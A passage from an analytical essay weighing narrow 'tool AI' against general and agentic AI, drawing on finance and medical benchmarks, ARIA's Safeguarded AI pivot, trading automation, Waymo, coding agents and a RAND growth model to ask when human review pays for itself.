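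Relins and Birks are less convincing when they judge the model rather than the product built on it, counting any system that includes a general-purpose model as general, however narrow its task. Testers can measure a product's error rate if its possible answers are limited and there is a way to learn which were right, whatever model it uses. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared a DeepHealth product that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. That model may be too specialized to fall under Relins and Birks' rule, but testers can compare the product's marks with radiologists' findings regardless of what produced them. They could also score a chatbot that could answer only "sepsis" or "no sepsis".

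The underlying model still matters because its owner may change it without notice, which makes the old test results unreliable, and because a customer can't inspect its training data for bias. A buyer could deal with the first problem by insisting on a fixed version and testing each replacement. Preferring narrow tools is also expensive if each of the 43 police forces in England and Wales has to build its own. Sharing one tool and one evaluation would cost much less, although each force would still need to test the tool locally, as the hospitals did.

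### Proofs, error rates and paperwork

These regimes produce evidence of different strengths. A proved property holds for every input if the assumptions behind it are true, as with a solver's certificate that a plan is optimal. A measured error rate holds, within a margin of error, for cases like those tested. A documented process shows that competent people took the required steps, but the reader must judge how much safer that made the product. Aguirre's standard requires both a probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

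| Evidence | Grade | Does it give a failure rate? | Reason to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4's proof | Proved property | No | Strong for the code, if the hardware works as assumed |
| New Epic model at four health systems | Measured error rate | Yes | Strong at those sites until patients or practices change |
| Typical cleared imaging device | Measured error rate | Yes, on stored scans | Weaker for other hospitals |
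| Level A aircraft software | Documented process | No | A good safety record for similar software |
| Bank model validation | Documented process, with some measurement | Sometimes | Depends on the reviewers |

Only a measured error rate meets the standard by itself, and meeting it doesn't make a system safe. The new Epic model's error rates are well supported, but it missed 40% of cases at the setting Wong and colleagues tested. Even this bad figure is useful, because a hospital can plan around a known weakness, for example by keeping its nurses' own checks.

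Failure rates are impractical to measure for the most dangerous uses. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic as for jet engines, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show this. Engineers therefore rely on the development process in DO-178C and on backup systems, and they don't derive a failure rate for the software from the standard.

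A developer can establish more by combining a proof with measurements. Suppose engineers prove that a stop command always halts a machine if its processor and power supply are working. If years of records show that one or the other fails once in a million hours, the stop command should fail no more often than that. The calculation also assumes that the engineers specified "stop" correctly and that a person will notice a problem in time to use the command. The engineers would have to estimate how often people notice in time from trials with real operators, as the ACAS X developers had to do for pilots.

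## Do general models replace specialized ones?

Since 2023 buyers of narrow systems have been able to compare them with general models, and finance has the longest run of comparisons.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, described a language model it had trained for finance. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports a model of about 50 billion weights, trained for about 53 days on 512 graphics processors. That is roughly 650,000 processor-hours, which *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on an open alternative, estimated to cost $2.67 million. Bloomberg compared its model with three general models it could run itself. BloombergGPT came first on four of five public financial tests and a very close second on the fifth. On Bloomberg's own sentiment tests it averaged 62 points, compared with 36 for the best rival.

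Those competing models were soon out of date. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran the same kinds of test on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance. They also collected the scores of much smaller models that other researchers had trained for one task each.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
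|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about earnings reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |
| Judging sentiment in news and microblogs | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Judging sentiment in news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in loan agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |

The first row shows accuracy, and the others show F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses correct answers or gives wrong ones. Bloomberg split the sentiment data its own way, so the two sentiment comparisons are approximate.

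GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, and led by 33 points on the questions about earnings reports, which require arithmetic. But the small models easily beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines and finding names, and they also beat it at identifying how two companies or people were related (56 to 47). BloombergGPT was in the worst position, because a buyer could get better reasoning from GPT-4 and better extraction from a far smaller model.

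In April 2026 Wayne Barlow, who runs Bloomberg's terminal products, said that BloombergGPT had been a research model and was "not used at all in any of our products", according to A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*. Bloomberg now combines commercial models, models with downloadable weights and its own small custom models. *FinGPT* had warned that a finance model would go out of date and be costly to retrain. Bloomberg could have afforded to retrain BloombergGPT even every quarter, for about $11 million a year, but it probably had little reason to do so once it could buy stronger models.

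### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Specialized language models still trail general ones on harder financial work. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on finding errors in financial documents. DianJin-R1-7B, a finance model, had an F1 of 16, higher than the general model its developers started from. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of almost the same size, scored 40. The finance model was trained on other financial tasks, so a model trained specifically to find errors might do better. But its developers would risk being overtaken each time a better general model appeared, and would have to adapt that one too.

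*InvestPhilBench* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where adapting a model to finance brings large gains in classifying text and finding names but doesn't close the gap in complex reasoning. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), written by developers of finance models, argues that general models need adaptation and cites a carefully tuned model that beat much larger ones at a specific task. These claims are compatible because the specialized models succeed mostly on simpler tasks.

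General models also know a lot about specialized fields. In *JFinBench* (2026), a set of recent Japanese financial certification exams, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8 overall and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.6. The exception was the tax accountant exam, where no model scored above 79.4.

In chip design, a general model has beaten an algorithm that engineers wrote for the job. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of arranging 24 image-recognition calculations on a chip. It scored them by multiplying the energy each calculation used by the time it took, so lower is better. The specialized algorithm averaged 80.2, and a single agent built on Gemma-4-31B, a general model, averaged 43.1. The scores cover only the finished designs, not what each method cost to run.

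The medical evidence concerns size more than specialization. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve language models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve were right on 47% of the questions, and all twelve were wrong on only 107. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 107 and judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. Tests like these leave little room for a specialized model to show an advantage. They are also a poor guide to performance in a hospital, as Epic's sepsis model showed.

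Easy tests can make models look interchangeable in other fields too. *FrontierMat* (2026) reports that two Qwen models both score about 95% on an older materials-science test but differ by 18.7 points on its own harder one. On the harder test, 39% of the problems were not solved by any general-purpose model. Specialized models might solve some of them, but they might also fail.

### What each answer costs

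General models work faster than professionals. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), human experts took 18.3 hours on average to build a financial model and scored 77.2%, while GPT-5.4 took about an hour and scored 70.9%. Graders found that fixing the AI's work was sometimes less efficient than starting over, so the time saved is less than the difference of about 17 hours. Stronger models have come out since that test in April 2026.

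A specialist also has to compete with the general model's price. In *IPO Finance Agent* (2026), Qwen 3.7 Max scored 78.9% on questions about a stock offering and cost $0.30 per question. A firm that asked 10,000 such questions a year would pay $3,000, which wouldn't cover a week of a specialist vendor's engineering.

A small model is cheaper than a general one when a company repeats a simple task often enough. Suppose a general model costs a tenth of a cent per headline classified, and a small model costs a hundredth of that to run but needs $50,000 a year for labeling and maintenance. The small model becomes cheaper at about 50 million headlines a year. If the general model's price halves, the threshold rises to about 100 million. Barnett was right that specialized products can be cheaper to run, but the savings depend on high volume and shrink as general models' prices fall. Speed is another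 reason to use specialized models, and Barlow mentioned it as one of Bloomberg's reasons.

The medical results suggest that users could also save money by sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. But someone has to judge which questions are hard before knowing the answers, and a mistake could cost far more than the large model's fee.

### Does the model get it right every time?

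A company that automates a task needs the system to be right consistently, and an average score may not show whether it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

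Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A factory might therefore still want a narrow vision system to read its gauges. The exam overstates how often models fail in ordinary use because it includes only questions that at least one of five models got wrong.

*EarthRecord* (2026) asked each model the same 226 questions about satellite images three times, which makes it possible to separate inconsistency from inability. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and inconsistent on 13. Taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy only from 88.8% to 89.8%, because most of its errors recur. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, was inconsistent on 83 questions. It was right 62% of the time on a single run but all three times on only 41%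 of the questions, so a buyer who chooses a cheaper general model may lose more in consistency than in average accuracy.

Neither test included narrow systems, which have a consistency problem of their own. A conventional classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, but it can fail badly when the input changes. The small model that scored 83 at finding names in loan agreements had been trained on similar documents. Li and colleagues found that the same type of model scored only 17, well below GPT-4, when it was trained on general text.

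### An artificial market with a generalist in it

Qi and colleagues also tested whether one agent with every tool would drive out agents with one tool each. They built a market where agents bid for the right to act. Each agent has a fixed bid and a condition for waking up. The highest bidder awake acts next, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward. Suppose one agent bids 3 to find a company filing, another bids 5 to calculate the answer, and a correct answer earns 10. The first agent pays 3 and receives 5, and the second pays 5 and receives 10, so both make a profit. Agents also pay rent, and those that run out of money disappear. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

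On a financial research test, the market's accuracy rose from 45% to 60% over 30 training tasks, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45%. The researchers then added a generalist with all four tools to the market. It multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th tasks and then shrank back to one copy, while the specialists in company filings and web searches grew to between five and eight copies each. The researchers think this happened because the specialists' instructions became precise about a few common mistakes, such as using the wrong fiscal year, while the generalist's instructions filled up with cautions about everything.

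This result is weak evidence about whether specialized models can survive, because every agent in the market was the same general model with different instructions. Making a new specialist took a paragraph of text, with no data to collect and no vendor to pay. The program also set each new agent's bid slightly above those of its competitors, so an agent could bid high just because it was new. The experiment does support Drexler's idea of dividing work into bounded services, but in the chip-design test, dividing the work improved the score only from 43.1 to 39.3 (lower is better), far less than the gain from replacing the specialized algorithm with a general model.

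### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If the best narrow services run on general models, a developer might try to keep the useful part of the model and discard the rest. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies two obstacles to this. The paper, co-written by the tool-AI advocate Max Tegmark, also suggests that a collection of narrow tools might reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

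The first obstacle is that a network may need broad training to learn a narrow skill. Michaud and colleagues tested this with strings of zeros and ones. In each of four small tasks, a network had to determine whether four particular positions, out of 64, contained an odd or even number of ones. In a combined task, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the combined one, typically within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone had learned it after 2 billion examples.

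The small tasks help because their answers are the building blocks of the combined one. If p₁ to p₄ are the four small answers, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the combined answer is

p = p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ p₃ ⊕ p₄

where ⊕ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that trains only on the combined task gets no credit for finding part of the right set.

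Michaud and colleagues call this task "fairly contrived" and point out that driverless cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Similarly, AlphaFold became excellent by learning about proteins. Broad training may therefore be necessary for some narrow products and useless for others, and nobody can yet reliably tell which without trying.

The other obstacle is that a network doesn't keep each skill in its own place. The researchers trained networks on two unrelated groups of tasks, then removed the neurons that mattered least to one group, hoping to lose the other. After they had cut as much as the wanted skill could stand, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted skill. The outcome varied from network to network. They got a cleaner result by first training the network with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights,

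R(θ) = Σ √(Σ θᵢ²)

where the inner sum covers the weights of one neuron and the outer sum covers all the neurons. This pushes whole neurons toward zero. After that, they could not recover the unwanted skill however much or little they cut.

The researchers also tried more realistic models. They reduced a network that recognized handwritten digits to one that recognized only even digits, and reduced Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, to one for Python code. In both cases, reducing the general model and briefly retraining it worked better than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But with Llama, removing random parts worked about as well, after retraining, as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The researchers didn't test what else either reduced model could still do.

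A company could sell the reduced Llama as a cheaper Python tool, but it could not claim on this evidence that the tool had lost Llama's other abilities. A buyer who cared about that would need testers to try to retrain the unwanted skills. If reducing a general model is the cheapest way to make good narrow models, a ban on general models would make many narrow ones more expensive.

### ARIA's £18 million

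Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to fund specialized AI with safety guarantees. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer. ARIA's June 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a secure facility that would contain advanced AI and use it to produce "narrower AI applications with mathematical guarantees of safety in their contexts of use". The customers would be operators of critical infrastructure.

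ARIA offered a single award of £18 million for the machine learning this required. The winner had to be a British nonprofit with world-class cybersecurity and at least £3.6 million from other sources. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up or partnering with a separate nonprofit. ARIA also asked applicants to predict how much of their progress by the end of 2027 would come from general improvements in AI.

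Applications closed on October 1, 2025, and on November 28 ARIA announced that it would not make the award. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought general models would soon supply many of the capabilities the specialists were supposed to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately.

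ARIA abandoned more of the plan in 2026. It dropped a second round of funding for physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity, according to the program's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The page says rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Projects already under way continued, including one on medicine supply chains. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over as director.

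In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the new plan was to spend the £18 million on tools that let fleets of AI agents write software and prove it correct. She also thought it less likely that governments would soon agree to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results.

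ARIA canceled the award because it forecast that general models would probably overtake a two-year project, so the specialists and general models were never tested against each other. Even so, the decision is a bad sign for anyone trying to finance specialized AI. ARIA cared about safety, didn't need a profit and had already paid teams to prepare proposals, so a private investor would have even less reason to wait two years for such a project.

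### How a small checker can accept a large proof

ARIA's new plan works only if checking a result is much easier than producing it. That is true of the certificate that comes with a solver's best plan. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, extends the idea to almost any statement people can express precisely. Its kernel, a small program, tests whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones under fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how. As Dalrymple pointed out, it is harder to cheat than an ordinary software test, because a proof has to cover every case, not just those the tester tried.

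AI has already helped to produce checked work on some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and a Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, both from 2026. People can rely on such a proof without following every step. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, but that statement is short. The original hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½, and the generalized one makes a similar claim about a family of related functions.

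The leading models still fail at some elementary tasks, such as counting coffee mugs. A system that sometimes miscounts mugs can still produce a proof people should believe, because the checker rejects its bad attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the system needs ten attempts on average, and the nine failures use only time and computing power. Without a checker, the user would get, on average, nine wrong answers for every right one.

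The method also works for some machines. Suppose an AI designs a heating controller, and a proof shows that the controller shrinks the gap between the actual and desired temperature by at least 20% each minute. A room that starts 10 degrees too cold will be within about 1.1 degrees of the desired temperature after ten minutes, because 10 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1.07. Checking this takes only a little algebra, even if nobody understands how the AI found the controller. But the proof relies on a model of the room, and it no longer applies if someone leaves a window open.

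Ammann therefore expects trust to shift to the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone could prove it, but a hospital has no comparable statement of what a good triage decision is. A general model that writes an optimization problem can likewise get a valid certificate for the wrong problem. A customer also needs evidence that the proof applies to the software running on its machines. For translation or legal advice, it may be impossible to write a specification that captures most of what the customer wants.

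### Vindication or concession?

ARIA's experience supports the generality objection as it applies to how the tools are built. The agency set out to fund specialized machine learning and ended up relying on the general models that many advocates of tool AI hoped to make unnecessary. Bloomberg similarly bought general models instead of putting its own into its products. Small models remain better or cheaper for some frequent, well-defined tasks, but that doesn't show they can do most of what people want from AI.

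ARIA's plan supports a more limited version of tool AI, in which the product is narrow and verified but the AI agents that make it are not. That is enough for people who mainly worry about faulty software in a power grid. It doesn't satisfy Aguirre, because fleets of agents that write software and prove it correct could develop the combination of properties he would prohibit. ARIA chose agents for speed and scale. The proof checker, Lean, doesn't require them, because it would also accept a proof from a system that only answered questions.

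One product Dalrymple suggested was a firewall with a proof that it works. A water company could install it and rely on it for one job. The proof would cover the firewall, but the general agents that wrote it would still be available for other work.

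## Does competition turn advisory tools into agents?

Traders, drivers and programmers have all used software that advised them while they made the decisions, and in each of these jobs some companies now let the software act. If Gwern's argument is right, this will happen wherever keeping a person in the decision costs more than it saves. Trading and driving test the argument better than programming does, because their software stayed narrow, so a switch to general models can't explain the change.

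### Trading shares without a trader

Computers gave stock traders prices and suggestions long before they placed orders themselves. In 2000, Goldman Sachs employed 600 people to trade American shares at its New York headquarters. MIT Technology Review reported that by 2017 two were left, and automated programs did the rest of the trading with support from 200 engineers. Staff in comparable jobs at the largest banks earned about $500,000 a year. At that rate, the 600 traders would have cost $300 million a year, and the bank would have saved about $200 million a year even if it paid the engineers as much.

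A human trader was also too slow. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) studied races on the London Stock Exchange in which several firms tried to trade on the same price change. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long, so a firm that waited for a person's approval would lose every race. Each race was worth very little, but the paper estimated their total value at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Most of that money moves from slower traders to faster ones, so firms had to automate even though society gained little from the extra speed. Investors did benefit from automation more generally. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) found that it narrowed the gap between buying and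 selling prices for large companies' shares.

Knight Capital's loss in August 2012 suggests how much money a person overseeing the trades might have saved. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers, and obsolete code on that server kept sending orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. If the losses built up evenly, somebody who stopped the program after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Trading firms rely on automatic limits on what a program may buy or lose, and on people who can shut it down, but they have not gone back to approving each order.

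### Driverless taxis

Google's driverless-car project, which became Waymo, first considered a product that kept the driver in charge. Around 2013 it lent employees cars that could steer themselves on highways and told them to keep watching the road. Cameras in the cars recorded people using their phones, putting on makeup and, in one case, sleeping. The company gave up on shared driving and set out to build cars that needed no driver. Competition played little part in that decision. The company made it because people stopped checking the software before it was reliable enough to drive unsupervised.

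Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). It operates in 15 American cities (Reuters, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, 2026).

California's data allow a rough estimate of how much Waymo saves by not using drivers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 4.08 million rides and 33.3 million miles in the third quarter. If the cars averaged 15 miles per hour, they drove for 2.2 million hours, and drivers paid $25 an hour would have cost about $55 million, or almost $14 a ride. Waymo's remote staff helped a car 161,824 times. If each case took five minutes at the same hourly rate, the help cost about $340,000, or 8 cents a ride. The true cost is higher, because Waymo also pays staff to wait for the next call, but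 it would have to be many times higher to cancel the saving. Almost half of the miles carried no rider, and those miles would have cost much more with a paid driver.

The saving is small compared with what the business spends. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and other ventures, took in $372 million that quarter and lost $2.05 billion, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Even if Waymo saved five times as much on California drivers, that would be only about $280 million a quarter. Investors are willing to wait for a profit. The company raised $16 billion from them in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to Browning (2026), in *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*. A narrow system can therefore attract a great deal of money, though Waymo probably attracted this much because it replaces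 drivers instead of advising them.

Removing the driver also seems to have made the cars safer. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. Waymo chose the method, but it adjusted for where its cars drive. Police reports also miss some human crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The distance is too short for a firm conclusion about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about three at the American rate of a little over one per 100 million miles.

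### Coding assistants

GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested the next few lines of a program, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. GitHub reported that users accepted about 30% of suggestions. By 2025 several companies were selling agents that edited whole projects, ran the tests and tried again when a test failed.

Checking an assistant's work could take more time than the assistant saved. In an early 2025 trial by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Much better tools have come out since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still good evidence that checking a tool's work can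 use up all the time it saves without the user noticing.

The best evidence on autonomy comes from products that let users choose whether to approve an agent's actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Users seem to replace approval with monitoring as they gain experience, although the difference may instead arise because people who distrusted the agent stopped using it.

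Anthropic did not quantify the burden of the approvals, but a simple case suggests that it comes from the interruptions. Suppose an agent works for two hours, takes 60 actions, and needs 30 seconds of a programmer's time to approve each one. The approvals take only half an hour in total, but they arrive every two minutes, so the programmer can't do much else during those two hours. With a single review at the end, the programmer could supervise several agents or do other work.

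| Product | What the person did | Cost of the human step | Gain from removing it | Breadth afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | Chose each trade | About $300 million a year at one bank, plus lost races | About $200 million a year, plus a chance to win races | Still only trades |
| Waymo | Drove, or watched the road | Almost $14 a ride | Most of that, and fewer serious crashes | Still only drives |
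| Coding assistants | Accepted each suggestion or action | Hours of a programmer's attention | Time for other work; no reliable total | Very broad, since general models do the work |

The table supports the autonomy objection but not the generality objection. Trading programs and Waymo's cars are both narrow, but a rule that a person must approve each decision would ban them. They earn or save money partly because they act without that approval.

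Advice can also have much the same effect as action. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that so many drivers follow Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, that its directions change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Each driver approves their own route, but this does little to control the combined effect.

### RAND's two worlds

Some of the economic case for agents concerns whole economies. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, compares an economy that uses AI only to assist people with one that lets AI replace them. The production equations are:

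Tool World: Y = Kᵅ(AH)¹⁻ᵅ
Agent World: Y = Kᵅ[A(H + ωN)]¹⁻ᵅ

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and H is the number of human workers. Capital's share of output, α, is 0.35. N is the number of AI agents, and each can do the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. If the agents together did as much work as the human workforce, total labor would double and output would rise by about 57%, even if capital and technology stayed the same.

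Technology improves through research:

dA/dt = λRᵝAᵠ

R is research effort, and λ sets the initial pace. In Tool World, R = (1 + ψₜ)S, where S is the number of human researchers and ψₜ is the boost that tools give each one, from 10% to 90%. In Agent World, R = S + ψₐM, where M is the number of AI researchers and ψₐ is the number of humans each one is worth, from 1 to 20. With Sytsma's values of β = 1 and φ = 0.45, technology grows at a rate of λR/A⁰·⁵⁵, so each doubling of A requires about 46% more research effort to maintain that rate. Sytsma treats a higher φ as making ideas harder to find, which would need a minus sign that the equation lacks. On either reading, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising.

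Tool World can raise R only as fast as it trains people. In Agent World the number of agents grows with the stock of computing hardware, which gets cheaper each year. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster than the stock of hardware.

Most of the model's inputs are uncertain, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times. Each run drew the uncertain values from wide ranges, using a method that spreads the draws evenly, and simulated both worlds year by year from the same starting point in 2025 until 2045. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World, 5.8% in Agent World and 1.8% without any AI. The mean gap between the two worlds was 3.8 percentage points and the median was 2.6. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by a tiny margin, when agents were inefficient and computing power was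 scarce.

An extra 3.8% a year for 20 years would make an economy about 2.1 times as large (1.038²⁰). The average ratio is 3.6 because a few runs have explosive growth. Suppose nine runs out of ten have a gap of 2.6 points and the tenth has a gap of 14.6. The mean is 3.8 and the median 2.6, as in Sytsma's results. Nine of the Agent Worlds end up about 1.7 times as large as their Tool Worlds and the tenth about 15 times as large, so the average ratio is 3.0. Sytsma's most extreme runs have much larger gaps than this. A single run in which Agent World ended up 1,000 times as large would add 1.0 to the average across all 1,000 runs. The 1.7 therefore describes the typical run better than the 3.6.

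Most of the gap follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. Growth in Tool World depends on the human population and growth in Agent World does not, so Agent World was almost bound to grow faster. For the model, Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe, that they can replace people perfectly, and that the transition causes no disruption. Sytsma acknowledges all of this and presents the worlds as extremes, not forecasts.

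The model also changes breadth and autonomy together. Tool World has narrow systems that assist people, and Agent World has general systems that replace them. A driverless taxi is narrow and replaces people, so it belongs in neither. The model leaves out rival firms and countries, so it can estimate the gains from using agents but not whether competition would force anyone to use them. The largest gains come from AI systems that do research, mostly in runs where they make up at least 90% of the research workforce. When they make up less than a quarter, the gain is marginal. Automating taxis or share trading would therefore bring an economy little of the gain the model predicts.

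Sytsma also calculated that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for the growth lost up to 2045. The figure depends on how risk-averse a society is. That is an enormous sum, but a society that saw a serious chance of catastrophe could reasonably accept the loss.

### How well agents do paid work

Agent World needs agents at least as good as the people they replace. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

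These scores are close to the point where hiring an agent starts to save money. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and an agent's attempt costs $30 to run and $100 to review. If the attempt fails, the customer hires the freelancer. At a 2.5% success rate, the average project costs $715. At 21% it costs $604, so the agent saves nothing. At 41.3% it costs $482, a saving of about 20%. But the customer still has to review the work, because otherwise most of what they accepted would be worse than a professional's.

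Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task. Graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra 65% on average and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for companies that hope to replace their reviewers with another copy of the model.

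Epoch AI is one small organization with demanding standards, and many customers would accept lower-quality work. Still, both tests suggest that in late 2026 most firms would lose quality if they removed people from this kind of work. If the Remote Labor Index keeps rising as it did over the past year, that may soon change.

### When a human check saves money

A review is worth paying for if it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of jobs and a reviewer, who costs $50 per job, catches 80% of those mistakes. The review is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than 50/(0.02 × 0.8), or $3,125. If the agent improves and makes serious mistakes in only 0.2% of jobs, the threshold rises to $31,250. As Gwern expected, better agents make reviewers harder to justify, but reviewers stay worthwhile for much longer at a refinery, where mistakes cost more, than at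 a firm that writes photo captions.

Long jobs give a firm more reason to keep people involved. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent might face a roughly constant risk of failure for each hour of work. Its chance of finishing a job is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

where t is how long the job would take a person and h is the length of job at which the agent succeeds half the time. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, mentions a benchmark on which h had doubled every seven months and reached two hours by mid-2025. Suppose it is now 16 hours. The agent would finish a 40-hour job 18% of the time, so it would need between five and six attempts on average. If a reviewer spent eight hours on each, the reviews would take 45 hours, longer than doing the job by hand.

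The firm could instead divide the job into five eight-hour stages and check each one before the next begins. The agent would complete each stage 71% of the time, and the reviews would take about 11 hours in total. This assumes that the job divides neatly and that the reviewer misses nothing. If the agent becomes more reliable as it gets further into a job, checking in stages is still better, but by less. A profit-seeking firm would therefore keep some checkpoints. It would have no reason to approve each of the hundreds of actions in between, so the system would still be an agent.

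Software can do some of the checking at almost no cost. A programmer's tests can reject bad code within minutes, which helps explain why agents caught on in programming first. Nobody has a comparable test for a legal opinion or a marketing plan.

Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks organizations will hold agents back more than technology will. An employee can start using a chatbot alone, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers needs information from colleagues who may prefer to hide it, and the suppliers have to agree to deal with it. Bryan asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that no person could read, and who would be liable for it. He compares agents to electricity, which lit farmhouses quickly but took decades to transform farming, because farms first needed new equipment, new standards and a rural grid.

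The three products fit this account fairly well. Stock exchanges already accepted electronic orders, Waymo controls its cars and its app, and a programmer can try an agent on one project. None of them required a chain of other businesses to reorganize, although Waymo needed permission to use the roads. Agents that buy, sell and negotiate for a company will probably spread more slowly. Bryan expects a delay, perhaps of many years, rather than a permanent barrier. A competitor founded around agents would have no old arrangements to change.

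### Mistakes that other people pay for

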